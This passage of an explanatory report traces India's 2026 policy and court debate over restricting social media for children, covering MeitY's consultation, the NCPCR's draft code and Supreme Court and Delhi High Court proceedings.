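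The Union government has not settled on a position. In July 2026 the prime minister praised Australia's law, while MeitY's top civil servant said there was no final decision on restricting under-16s, according to Prokerala's *Centre in talks with stakeholders on social media curbs for kids* (2026). Hindustan Times' *MeitY to consult civil society on child safety, study social media harms* (2026) reported that the ministry planned to consult civil society and study the harms before deciding on a policy. The consultation concluded in August that a blanket ban would not be effective, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY consultation says blanket social media ban for children won't be effective* (2026). This conclusion is advice from a meeting with civil-society organisations and does not bind the government.

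The National Commission for Protection of Child Rights, a state body, was meanwhile drafting a code of conduct for platforms. The 2023 paper had proposed that MeitY issue a code of practice, but no public source connects the two codes.

Judges have mostly left the question of a ban to the government. The Supreme Court declined in April 2025 to hear a plea to ban under-13s from social media, saying it was a matter of policy, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court refuses to entertain PIL seeking social media ban for children*. The Delhi High Court took the same view of Dua and Gupta's petition on 20 August 2026. It told the government to consider their proposals and issue a reasoned order but set no deadline, according to LiveLaw (2026). The court did not rule on whether a ban would be lawful or wise.

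The Supreme Court has since become more willing to press the government. On 28 September, in the Alliance's case, Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked the government to consider binding directions that would make platforms conform to Indian law on minors. The directions would come under the rules for online intermediaries, which platforms must follow to keep their protection from liability for what users post. Roy's *Supreme Court asks Centre to consider framing rules to regulate social media* reports that the Solicitor General replied that something "should be done and will be done". Such directions could bind platforms before the DPDP Act's duties begin. They could also end up requiring a parent's consent for every child's account, since the complaint behind them is that children cannot make contracts.

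On 16 October the court asked the government to respond to the school's petition as well. IANS reported that the next hearing would be on 3 December, but Roy's *Supreme Court seeks Centre's response to plea seeking ban on social media* gave the date as 7 December. The court was still examining minors' access in late November, according to Hindustan Times' *Who protects children already online?* (2026).
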